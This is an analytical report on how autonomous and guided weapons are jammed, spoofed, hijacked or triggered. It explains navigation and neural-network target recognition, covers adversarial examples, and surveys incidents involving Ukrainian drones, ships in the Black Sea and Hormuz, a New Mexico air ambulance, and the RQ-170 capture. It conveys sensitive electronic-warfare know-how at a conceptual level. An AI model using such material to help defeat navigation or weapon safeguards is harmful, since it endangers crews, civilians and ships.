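# Sensor spoofing and hijacking of autonomous weapons: the recorded incidents and what they show

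## What an autonomous weapon senses and how that can be interfered with

On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones bound for targets in Russia struck an oil depot at Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres inside Latvia, and damaged four empty storage tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister blamed the diversion on Russian electronic warfare, the military use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or detect an opponent (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026).

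A weapon that guides itself relies only on what its receivers, sensors and data links supply. Sensor spoofing means feeding it false signals through those channels, and hijacking means taking command of it. Both matter more as armed forces let software make decisions that a pilot or gunner used to make, since there may be nobody left who can notice that something is wrong. How well either method works against autonomous weapons in particular is harder to establish than reports of stray drones suggest, partly because people apply the word "autonomous" to very different machines.

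### Which weapons count as autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons, describes them as weapons that, once someone has activated them, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). "Engage" here means attack. The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses nearly the same definition, describing weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive expressly includes weapons whose operators can watch and call off an attack, provided the weapon can attack without them. It dates from January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington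 research institute CSIS.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what it means to "select" a target. Under the American directive, a weapon is only semi-autonomous if it attacks nothing but individual targets, or specific groups of targets, chosen by an operator. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, because an operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of that model has left the selection to the weapon. Diplomats in Geneva have come to a similar view. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under a United Nations convention, worked from a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), under which a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. According to a United Nations transcript of a later session, the chair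 explained that this includes a weapon that picks its own objects from within a given class. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair. On either reading, a drone ordered to hit the fuel tanks at a given depot is not an autonomous weapon, but the same drone ordered to search a region for fuel tanks is.

Real weapons have different degrees of autonomy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, since autonomy depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. The table lists five familiar kinds of weapon in rough order of how much they decide on their own.

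| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What the weapon settles | Inputs it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-programmed strike drone | The route and the target's coordinates | Small corrections of course | Its position |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The area and, usually, the individual target | How to follow the target at the end of the flight; in some models, which object to hit | Its position, then its camera |
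| Loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) | The search area, the time limit, and a target or type of target | In autonomous modes, which object to hit and when | Its position, its camera or radar, often a data link |
| Close-in air defence | When to switch it on, and against what kind of threat | Which incoming object to fire at, and when | Radar |
| Sea mine | Where to lay it, and what sort of ship should set it off | When to explode, and so under which ship | Magnetic, acoustic or pressure sensors |

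The weapons in the first row are not autonomous under either definition, and those in the second and third may be, depending on the model and the mode. The Council on Foreign Relations article's examples of autonomous air defence are the US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's shipborne close-in guns, which entered service in the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than a person could. Mines are harder to classify. The American directive excludes them, although a mine attacks without further human action and nobody chooses which ship it hits. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a survey by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes autonomy, a system's latitude in reaching its goals, from intelligence, its ability to work out the best way to reach them. A sea mine has a great deal of autonomy but almost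 no intelligence, which helps an opponent fool it.

### Where it is, what it is looking at, what it has been told to do

Spazian and colleagues also recommend treating an autonomous weapon as a "system of systems", in which algorithms are joined to sensors, controls and moving parts, instead of judging it by its artificial intelligence alone. The parts that matter for studying interference are those that take in information. A mobile weapon needs to establish its position, identify what is in front of it and hold a set of orders, and an opponent can attack any of these.

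Most guided weapons get their position from satellites. GPS, the American system, is the best known of several, and GNSS is the general name for them. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time together with its own location. A receiver compares that time with its own clock, multiplies the delay by the speed of light, and obtains a distance. Because the receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, every distance comes out wrong by the same amount:

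measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. A signal that arrives just a millionth of a second late adds 300 metres to the measured distance.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground fainter than the background noise in the receiver, which can recover them only because it is built to look for their pattern. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away, a thousand times nearer than the satellite, delivers a signal a million times stronger for the same output. Governments publish the format of civilian signals so that anyone can build a receiver, and most of these signals carry no cryptographic mark to prove that they came from a satellite, although Europe's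 Galileo system has begun to add one. Armed forces have their own encrypted signals, which an outsider cannot readily imitate but can still drown out.

When the satellites fail it, a weapon can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the vehicle's own motion sensors. Accelerometers measure changes of speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up from the last known position. No radio signal enters the sum, so no radio signal can disturb it. The trouble is that errors add up as well. If the measured acceleration is off by a constant amount *b*, then after a time *t* the position is off by

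½ × *b* × *t*²

An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the weapon 1.8 metres off after one minute and 180 metres off after ten. Better instruments slow this drift but never eliminate it, and on long flights it grows in a more complicated way. Designers therefore tend to combine inertial and satellite navigation, using satellite fixes to correct the inertial estimate. The combined system can navigate without fixes for a while. False fixes are a worse problem than missing ones, because the computer may use them to change an inertial estimate that was right.

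A weapon needs only its own position to hit a building at known coordinates. To hit a target that moves, or whose location is only roughly known, it needs sensors that can identify the target. Air defences use radar, and naval mines respond to the noise, magnetism or pressure of a passing ship. Drones increasingly carry cameras for terminal guidance, the onboard recognition and tracking of a target in the last part of a flight. In many models, the operator selects the target on a screen and the drone follows it, even if the radio link then drops. In others, the software also selects the target.

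That software is usually a neural network, a program that engineers train on examples rather than write as a set of rules. An image enters as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result. The last layer produces a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "truck", "armoured vehicle" and "storage tank". During training, engineers run many thousands of labelled images through the network, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels. The weights normally stay fixed in the field, and the weapon treats an object as a target when its score passes a threshold the designers chose.

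A high score means that the picture resembles the training pictures of that category. It doesn't show who owns the object or which side of a border it is on. A Latvian officer has suggested that something like this happened at Rēzekne, where the tanks looked like targets in Russia, but no official has confirmed it (European Pravda, *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit*, 2026). The score can also be wrong in ways that a person would not predict. Vignard's UN disarmament paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), gives the example of a stop sign altered so that a driverless car's network takes it for a different sign. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Vignard adds that a software flaw may recur in every weapon of the same class, which makes a weakness in a recogniser more serious than a weakness in one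 gunner's eyesight.

Position and recognition also depend on each other. The US Department of Defense treats some homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous. To qualify, tactics and procedures must make it as likely as possible that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones the operator selected. This works only if the missile is where its crew expects it to be. If interference has moved it, the missile homes in on whatever matching target is in view, whether or not the operator selected it. A weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch has then in effect selected its own target. This is an inference from the wording of the department's directive, not a recorded event, but it suggests that a weapon's degree of autonomy can change in flight without anyone deciding to change it.

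The remaining input is the weapon's orders, most of which operators load before launch: a route or search area, a target or type of target, and a time limit. Some weapons also keep a data link open for new instructions, video, or an abort command. Weapons that the Pentagon calls operator-supervised need some such channel, since by definition a person must be able to step in and end an attack. Cutting the link after launch removes one way for an opponent to interfere, but it also leaves the owner unable to call the weapon back, and it doesn't address earlier tampering. Vignard points to commercial hardware and software as a source of weaknesses, whether deliberate or accidental.

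### Four kinds of interference

News reports use "jammed", "spoofed", "hacked" and "hijacked" loosely, often for the same event. Used precisely, the terms differ in what the adversary controls once the interference has succeeded.

Jamming covers a signal with noise so that the receiver loses it. Depending on its design, the weapon may then fly on by inertial navigation, circle, turn for home or come down. The adversary may welcome the result but does not control it, and may not learn where the weapon ended up.

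Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. It lets an adversary control the estimate of position, time or surroundings that the weapon uses to compute its next move. The weapon still carries out its original orders correctly, but using false data. How much the adversary gains depends on how well they can predict the weapon's response.

In a takeover, an adversary gains command of the weapon through its communications link or software and can redirect it, land it or switch it off. The weapon's sensors may still be working correctly. The adversary can give orders directly and does not have to guess how the weapon will react, as it would with spoofing.

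In triggering, the adversary controls when the weapon fires by presenting the conditions it was set to act on. Autonomous weapons are inherently open to this. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022), after launch such a weapon "self-initiates or triggers a strike in response to information from the environment", which it compares with a generalized "target profile". Anyone who can produce something that matches the profile can therefore cause a strike. Navies have relied on this for generations to clear mines. Minesweepers tow equipment that imitates a ship's noise and magnetism, so that mines go off where they do no harm.

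These categories can overlap. A dummy tank that draws a missile spoofs the missile's sensor and, by doing so, triggers the strike and determines when it happens. Triggering can also occur without spoofing, as when a real aircraft flies at an air-defence battery to make it fire.

Vignard quotes a different division, by the analyst Paul Scharre, into hacking, spoofing (sending false data) and "behavioral hacking", which exploits a system's predictable behaviour to make it act in a certain way. These correspond fairly closely to takeover, spoofing and triggering, with jamming left out. Scharre's terms describe the attacker's method, which suits someone designing a defence. But someone studying an incident afterwards tends to know little beyond the outcome, so a test based on who controlled what is easier to apply. The US Department of Defense groups jamming, spoofing and decoys with software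 errors and human mistakes in its definition of a weapon "failure".

A hypothetical drone sets out at night for a fuel depot 600 kilometres away. It carries a satellite navigation receiver, an inertial unit, a camera with software trained to recognise storage tanks, and a radio link that lets its operators change the target.

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise when the drone is halfway to its destination. The drone continues on inertial navigation, drifts, and arrives some kilometres to the south, where its camera shows only forest. The jamming has diverted the drone from its course, but no one chose where it went.

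On a second night, attackers spoof the drone by sending false signals that place it north of its true position, and its receiver accepts them. The autopilot turns south to compensate, which takes the drone off course while every reading on board shows it on course. If the attackers only wanted the drone gone, they have diverted it, as the jammers did. Steering it to a particular place is much harder and is much better evidence of what they intended.

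A third night is an example of takeover. The satellite fixes are accurate and the camera works, but an intruder has gained access to the link and enters a new destination, and the drone flies there without error. A fourth night is an example of triggering. Nobody interferes with the navigation or the orders, but a row of empty shells built to look like storage tanks stands some way short of the depot. The drone has instructions to attack the first tanks it finds, so it dives on them.

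A search party might find much the same thing in all four cases, a wreck far from any depot. Telling them apart would take records from the drone, its operators or radio spectrum monitoring. In most real incidents, at least one of these is missing or held by a party to the conflict.

### From the recorded incidents to autonomous weapons

Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross told reporters in August 2026 that autonomous weapons are in use, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which added that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Most of the recorded incidents of interference involve civilian ships and airliners, guided munitions that fly to fixed coordinates, and drones piloted by radio, rather than autonomous weapons. These incidents are evidence about autonomous weapons only if someone has shown that those weapons have the same weakness.

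Navigation incidents involving civilian vehicles are fairly easy to apply to autonomous weapons. A receiver that relies on civilian signals works on the same principles in a tanker as in a drone, so an incident at sea shows what can happen to the position estimate of any weapon with similar equipment and no independent check on it. It shows much less about a weapon that uses encrypted signals or compares the ground below with a stored map. If intruders seized a remotely piloted drone through its control link, the incident is relevant to autonomous weapons that keep such a link, but has little bearing on those that accept no commands after launch. Image-recognition experiments differ from weapon use mainly in their conditions. A network that misreads a road sign is related to the one in a drone, but the drone views its target from another angle, at speed, and perhaps through smoke or in infrared.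 Incidents involving air defences and mines apply most directly, because these systems already determine when to fire.

The same weakness may have different consequences for a crewed ship and an autonomous weapon. If a ship's display suddenly places it at an inland airport, the crew can look outside and see that the position is wrong. Vignard asked how operators could know, with communications cut, that an autonomous weapon was working properly and that nobody had compromised it. A weapon out of contact has only the cross-checks its designers gave it, and if those fail, its owners may not learn of the interference until it hits someone.

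## Jamming and false navigation signals: the record from munitions, ships and aircraft

Most of the public figures on what jamming does to guided weapons in combat come from Ukraine, and most of those describe 2023. The best known concern Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first fired them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russian electronic warfare units had adapted. In May 2024 the Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported a similar fall, to under 10 per cent, but over some months rather than six weeks. It also reported that Ukraine had abandoned the shell in 2023.

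The newspaper described a similar decline for JDAM, a guidance kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Within weeks of the kits' arrival in early 2023, bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of weapons purchasing, said in April 2024 that a small glide bomb launched from the ground by rocket had not worked in Ukraine. He blamed radio interference, rough launch conditions and the way crews used it.

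These weapons can receive encrypted military signals, so their failures are not evidence of spoofing. Jamming works on encrypted signals too, and the munition then drifts off course because it has only its motion sensors to navigate by. An acceleration error of 0.02 metres per second squared over the last minute of flight moves the point of impact by 36 metres, which is enough to miss a gun but may not matter against a large building.

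Neither percentage for Excalibur came with a count of shots or a definition of a hit, and bad target coordinates or faulty shells also cause misses. The figures are reasonable evidence of a steep fall in the hit rate, but not of its exact size. The weapons have also changed. The US Air Force ordered seekers in 2024 that let JDAM bombs home in on jammers, and Reuters reported in March 2025 that the ground-launched bomb was about to return to Ukraine after modifications and test firings. Comparable hit rates for the modified weapons do not seem to be public, so the 2023 figures can't be taken as the performance of munitions in 2026.

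None of these munitions chooses its own target, and the Ukrainian figures do not cover weapons that do. A shell that misses its coordinates usually just lands in the wrong place, but a weapon that searches for targets could drift just as far and end up over the wrong ones.

### The New Mexico crash

Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso, New Mexico, to collect a patient hit a mountainside, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area for an exercise. The National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary findings in June. Its investigators attributed the aircraft's loss of GPS to the jamming, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026).

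*NTSB: GPS Jamming Active Before C90 Accident* (Ryan, 2026) gives the sequence of events. At midnight a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that the aircraft had lost GPS and needed a heading. About a minute later the controller asked a supervisor to have the military stop jamming. Three other aircraft also lost GPS, and one of them needed help identifying a radio beacon on the ground. The ambulance crew, who had planned a satellite-guided approach, asked to use the airport's radio landing beams instead. At about 12:08, when they were some 31 miles from the airport, they reported seeing Ruidoso, and controllers cleared them to land by eye. ABC News reported that controllers then let the military resume jamming. The aircraft descended to 9,400 feet, climbed several hundred feet and struck the mountain at about 9,950 feet.

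The NTSB has not named a cause and expects to finish its final report in 2027. Walsh (2026), in *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident*, reported that the cause was still undetermined in August. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said in a news agency report carried by ABC that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane". The crew had a published warning that GPS might fail, other means of navigation, and headings from a controller.

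The crew had fewer alternatives than that list suggests. The airport's automated weather station was already out of service, and Ryan notes that neither instrument approach to the runway was authorised without a local altimeter setting. The approach the crew requested after losing GPS may therefore have been unavailable too, leaving only a visual landing at night in the mountains.

The crew could also tell a controller, who got the jammers switched off within minutes, an option closed to a weapon out of contact.

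### False positions at sea

A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost its signal, while a spoofed one keeps displaying a false position. The best public record of such false positions comes from ships. Passenger ships and larger cargo vessels must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity and the position, speed and course from its satellite receiver. If the receiver accepts a false signal, the transponder broadcasts the false position, and anyone with an archive of AIS messages can look for it later.

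In the June 2017 case that made GPS spoofing widely known, the master of a ship off Novorossiysk, on Russia's Black Sea coast, found that his GPS placed him at Gelendzhik airport, more than 30 kilometres away. He contacted nearby ships, and the transponders of at least 20 showed them at the same airport. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, later counted 9,883 suspected instances of spoofing, affecting 1,311 ships, in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria from 2016 onwards. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, also dates the first spoofing observed outside a test to 2016. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, he says that Russia was using it around places Vladimir Putin visited, probably to protect against drones.

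Twenty ships could all appear at one airport because of how a receiver corrects for delay. Humphreys explains that a spoofer imitates several satellites at once from a single antenna. All the false signals travel the same path to a given ship, so they are all delayed by the same amount. The receiver treats any delay common to every signal as an error in its own clock and subtracts it. This leaves the position built into the false signals, which is the same for every receiver that accepts them. Ships many kilometres apart therefore report the same position, or appear to move together along the same false track.

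### Measuring it worldwide

In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched for this shared displacement in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels worldwide between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Most of the data came from a commercial feed that combines satellites and ground stations.

Their software first examines each ship separately. Large ships change speed and direction slowly, so a simple rule predicts where one should be a few minutes later:

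predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, corrects its estimate of the ship's position with each new report. The software flags a report if it lies more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or places the ship on land. The distance and speed limits are generous, since ordinary receiver errors reach a few hundred metres at most and large merchant ships rarely exceed 25 knots. An episode begins only when at least 70 per cent of a ship's positions over half an hour break one of these rules, and it ends after two hours without a violation.

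A single ship reporting impossible positions is weak evidence of regional spoofing, because its transponder may be faulty, another vessel may be using its identity number, or its crew may be falsifying its position. The *Hyperion*, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, broadcast false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships in the same waters showed nothing unusual. To separate such cases from regional spoofing, the researchers drew a line from each ship's last good position before an episode to its first good position afterwards, and looked for places where lines from different ships crossed. They treated clusters of crossings as hotspots. They excluded ships whose anomalies never coincided with another ship's, and sorted them by their broadcast details. An identity number that kept changing its name or flag suggested reuse by several ships, while constant errors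 under a stable name suggested broken equipment.

The median hotspot contained ships from 30 flag states and five classes of vessel, and 72 per cent of them followed the same pattern of displacement. Crews could in principle produce this pattern by falsifying their positions in concert, but that would require extensive coordination across flag states and vessel classes.

The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7 per cent of the total, with a median length of 40 minutes. The episodes formed 31 persistent hotspots, which the researchers graded by the strength of the evidence. They regard 22 of these hotspots as strong cases of spoofing.

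| Grade | Hotspots | Where | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas | Distinctive pattern and outside reports |
| Newly identified | 9 | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | Distinctive pattern only |
| Suggestive | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers, Celtic Sea, Adriatic | Weaker pattern, no outside reports |

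The hotspots largely remained when the researchers varied their thresholds. At 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with any reported spoofing, the software never flagged more than 1 per cent of ships. But nobody has an independent record of which receivers took in false signals, so the rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown, as the paper's reviewers also pointed out. Raymaker and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound because the method misses small shifts, short episodes and interference with a single ship, but it is a lower bound only if false alarms are few.

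The Gulf of Mexico hotspot calls for the most caution. On 31 December 2024, nearly 200 ships there appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. At the peak, the strict criteria caught 13 vessels and the loose criteria 1,196. The researchers found the same jumps in public American data and favour spoofing as the explanation, perhaps from a military test. However, *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) deliberately excludes jumps that run almost exactly along a line of latitude or longitude, because an error in transmitting or decoding one coordinate produces the same pattern. That rule would probably have removed much of the Gulf event. A fault in AIS messages seems at least as good an explanation as spoofing.

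In the Baltic, the grading is wrong in the opposite direction. One of the "newly identified" hotspots is centred close to the Russian naval port of Baltiysk, in Kaliningrad. Winkel and colleagues note that other researchers have reported spoofing there, based on field observations.

*SeaSpoofFinder* covers mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Its test requires at least two ships to jump from the same area, with a radius of about 10 kilometres, to nearly the same point, within about 10 metres. Events recurred around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Novorossiysk, Sevastopol, Murmansk and Haifa. There was also a cluster in Moscow for two days in December, apparently from boats on the river. Ships at Haifa tended to appear near Queen Alia airport in Jordan, where Raymaker and colleagues had found ships off Gaza and Israel appearing a year earlier. The two groups used different data and different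 rules, so their agreement on this false location is better evidence than either study provides alone. Agreement between ships can still mislead. Around Amsterdam, events that look like data faults passed both stages of the *SeaSpoofFinder* test every day.

Neither study measures jamming, which leaves gaps in a ship's track instead of false positions. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, searched about 966 million messages from Korean coastal waters for both kinds of interference. They found 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 consistent with jamming, in which several ships fell silent at the same time. If other seas resemble Korea's, maps of false positions omit the more common kind of interference.

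### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

In May 2025 the *MSC Antonia*, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea off Jeddah and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped from its real route onto a straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found the same kind of line in their data from 21 January, when the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto a straight false track near Port Sudan, as did at least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres. The false tracks in the area matched the latitude of the *MSC Antonia*'s to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre.

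The match is so precise that the same source was probably still operating, or operating again, in May. It is also unlikely that anyone designed the false track for the *MSC Antonia*, since other ships had appeared on it months before. Industry reports attribute the grounding to spoofing, and the AIS record supports them to the extent that it shows false positions. It can't show how the officers on the bridge interpreted those positions, or why radar and depth soundings did not prevent the grounding.

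A false position that stays at sea and follows a straight track at a believable speed is more dangerous than one that puts the ship at an airport. Any sailor would reject the airport position, and a drone's software could too if its designers had thought to include a check for this, but the track at sea would pass that check.

### The Strait of Hormuz before and during the 2026 war

Raymaker and colleagues found that a sustained hotspot of interference existed in the Persian Gulf more than a year before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They place it at the Strait of Hormuz and say that monitoring could have given warning of the attack. But the coordinates they list for its centre are close to Abu Dhabi, some 250 kilometres from the strait. Several of their other long-lasting hotspots have not preceded a new war, so it is doubtful that any single hotspot can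 predict one.

GPS interference surged again in June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran. *Middle East on the Precipice*, published by Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, described vessels that falsely appeared to be in Iranian ports and the Omani desert. According to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025), nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region lost reliable GPS at least once in 24 hours at the peak. QatarEnergy reportedly stopped moving tankers near one of its ports at night, and container lines waited for daylight before entering the strait.

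War made the interference worse. In the first days, Windward found ships whose reported positions had been shifted to airports and a nuclear power plant. A week later, Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reported at least 30 clusters of interference, on land and at sea, from Saudi Arabia to Oman. One tanker reported a speed of 102 knots, according to DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*. The interference continued after the opening campaign, and JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, still described it as recurrent on 24 September. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, described shipping companies retraining crews in traditional navigation in November.

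| Period | Ships affected in the Gulf region | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, average over four days | About 970 a day | Windward |
| Weekend of 21–22 June 2025 | About 1,600, including small craft | The Maritime Executive |
| First days of the war, 2026 | More than 1,100 in 24 hours | Windward |
| 7 March 2026 | More than 1,650 | Windward |
| November 2026 | Up to 1,000 a day | Harding |

These counts give a sense of scale but are hard to compare, because at least the first four come from one company whose criteria may have changed. The company also tends to use "jamming" for cases where ships' reported positions are at airports, which this report calls spoofing.

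Crossings of the Strait of Hormuz fell from 120 on 26 February to five on 4 March. Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) named missiles and drones as the main reason, after eight attacks and several deaths on tankers. Interference added a risk of collision. Humphreys told Scientific American that an experienced crew soon realises its GPS is wrong and can steer by eye and radar. But the crew no longer has a reliable picture of the other ships, because each ship's transponder is broadcasting a false position. The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down. Groups of autonomous weapons that share their positions to keep apart could face the same problem, though none of the Hormuz reports concerns such a group.

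Humphreys says he is "quite certain" that Iran is responsible. This is his expert judgement, and AIS data cannot confirm it because they record the positions that receivers calculated, not where the signals came from. He also warns that merchant ships are easy victims. Their receivers are often about 15 years out of date, and some use only GPS on a single frequency, while an ordinary smartphone uses four satellite systems, so a modern drone may well be harder to fool than a tanker.

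### Airliners

Reports of interference with civil aircraft were rare before 2023, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Since then, affected areas have spread from north-eastern Europe to the Mediterranean, with others around Myanmar, the South China Sea and the border between India and Pakistan. Nearly all these areas are close to a conflict.

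The totals depend heavily on what people count. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, that lists 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. That is 0.77 events per 1,000 flights, or about one per 1,300. Jamming made up 25,756 of the events, a rise of 58 per cent, and spoofing 10,497, a rise of 375 per cent. The article describes the report as regional, but the rate implies about 47 million flights, so the data must cover much of the world.

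A separate workgroup on GPS spoofing estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered false signals between 15 July and 15 August 2024. EconoTimes also credits this estimate to ICAO, but OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for pilots and flight dispatchers, convened the workgroup. The ICAO figure averages about 500 spoofing events a month over 21 months, some 80 times fewer. Spoofing was growing quickly, so that average understates the summer of 2024, but growth can hardly explain such a large gap. The larger number estimates all flights exposed, while the smaller counts only reported events. The larger is therefore probably closer to how often receivers encounter false signals. It is less useful for judging how often those signals caused trouble.

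Percentages are even harder to compare. EconoTimes found the same 500 per cent increase in spoofing attributed to two different periods: January 2023 to September 2024, and the first eight months of 2024 alone. In the United States, where the army jams mainly for training and testing, Walsh cites figures from a pilots' association: four reported disruptions in 2020, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The New Mexico crash happened even though these numbers are far smaller than those from the Middle East.

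Besides loss of position, ICAO lists effects of jamming and false signals on terrain warnings, the broadcasts aircraft use to report their positions, and the clocks that synchronise communications and surveillance equipment. One false input can therefore reach several systems that a pilot might otherwise check against one another. A weapon that takes both its position and its time from the same receiver has the same weakness.

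### Disruption without aim

Kriezis and colleagues describe most of the spoofing observed outside tests as "non-targeted, wide-area attacks". The evidence from shipping fits that description. Spoofing has made ships appear to be at airports, which would not deceive a captain. Raymaker and colleagues think that vessels off Gaza were caught in signals meant for drones or missiles, and the vessels' false positions came in bursts that matched escalations in the fighting ashore. Humphreys suspects that the circles many ships appear to trace in the Gulf are the default pattern of cheap spoofing equipment rather than a shape anyone chose.

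Wide-area spoofing can still defeat a weapon. Suppose two drones with the same target, 60 kilometres apart, enter an area where a transmitter gives every receiver the same false position at an airport, and their autopilots accept it. Both calculate the heading from the airport to the target and turn onto it. They then fly parallel courses 60 kilometres apart, and most likely neither reaches the target. The transmitter's operator has spoiled both attacks without knowing where either drone was, but for the same reason cannot predict where the drones will come down.

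Steering a ship or aircraft to a chosen place would require knowing its true position and having a way to predict its response. A ship or aircraft that reports itself at the wrong airport doesn't show that anyone had either. This matters for reports of stray drones, because people often treat any large displacement as proof that someone deliberately redirected the drone.

Some deception at sea appears to be more selective, targeting individual ships. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the international shipping association BIMCO, warns that attackers near Hormuz have placed false AIS echoes close to a ship's course to make it turn or change speed. The echoes alter what the crew sees around the ship but not the ship's own satellite fix. The guidance describes attempts but does not establish that any ship responded as the attackers wanted.

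Targeted spoofing of satellite receivers may also be more common than the record suggests. The Georgia Tech method excludes shifts under 5 kilometres and anomalies confined to one ship, and the *SeaSpoofFinder* test requires the reported positions of at least two ships to jump to the same place. Neither would detect spoofing that gradually moved a single ship off course.

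## Redirected drones: drift, diversion and deliberate steering

When a drone comes down in the wrong country, officials often say that the enemy "redirected" it. They may mean that jamming merely knocked it off course or that someone chose where it landed. The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest, and each needs evidence that the one above it does not.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
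|---|---|---|
| Lost | The drone ended up somewhere its owner had not sent it | A wreck or radar track, and the planned route |
| Diverted | Interference caused this, rather than a fault, the weather or a planning error | Recordings of interference on the route at the right time, or the drone's own log |
| Steered into an area | An adversary chose the direction or region | A false signal that would push drones that way, or crash sites bunched more closely than aimless interference would leave them |
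| Steered to a chosen point | An adversary brought the drone to a particular place | Signals that followed this drone's real movements, or proof that someone had picked the place beforehand |

An adversary can steer drones into an area without tracking any of them, by broadcasting a false position that makes every autopilot that accepts it turn the same way. This counts as steering only if someone chose the false position for that effect, and a wreck seldom shows whether anyone did. An adversary that knows its jamming sends drones across a border, and keeps jamming, is diverting them but not steering them.

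### The American drone in Iran

Iran has made the most ambitious claim of deliberate steering. In early December 2011 its forces captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone operated by the CIA, near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. State television showed the aircraft almost intact. An unnamed engineer working on the drone told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications, which left it flying on autopilot, and then supplied false GPS positions. By this account, the drone landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that the two places had almost the same altitude, and that a discrepancy of a few metres had damaged the drone's underside.

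If that is right, Iran steered the drone to a chosen point. To do so, it would have had to keep the false position the same distance and direction from the true one all the way to the ground. A transmitter that gives every receiver the position of one airport, as in the Black Sea cases, could not do this.

American officials blamed a malfunction. One called the Iranian claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2015). Stephen Trimble, an aviation analyst, said in the same article that the drone might have run out of fuel and failed without Iranian interference. But officials could not at first explain how Iran had the aircraft in one piece if it had malfunctioned. Some later said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display.

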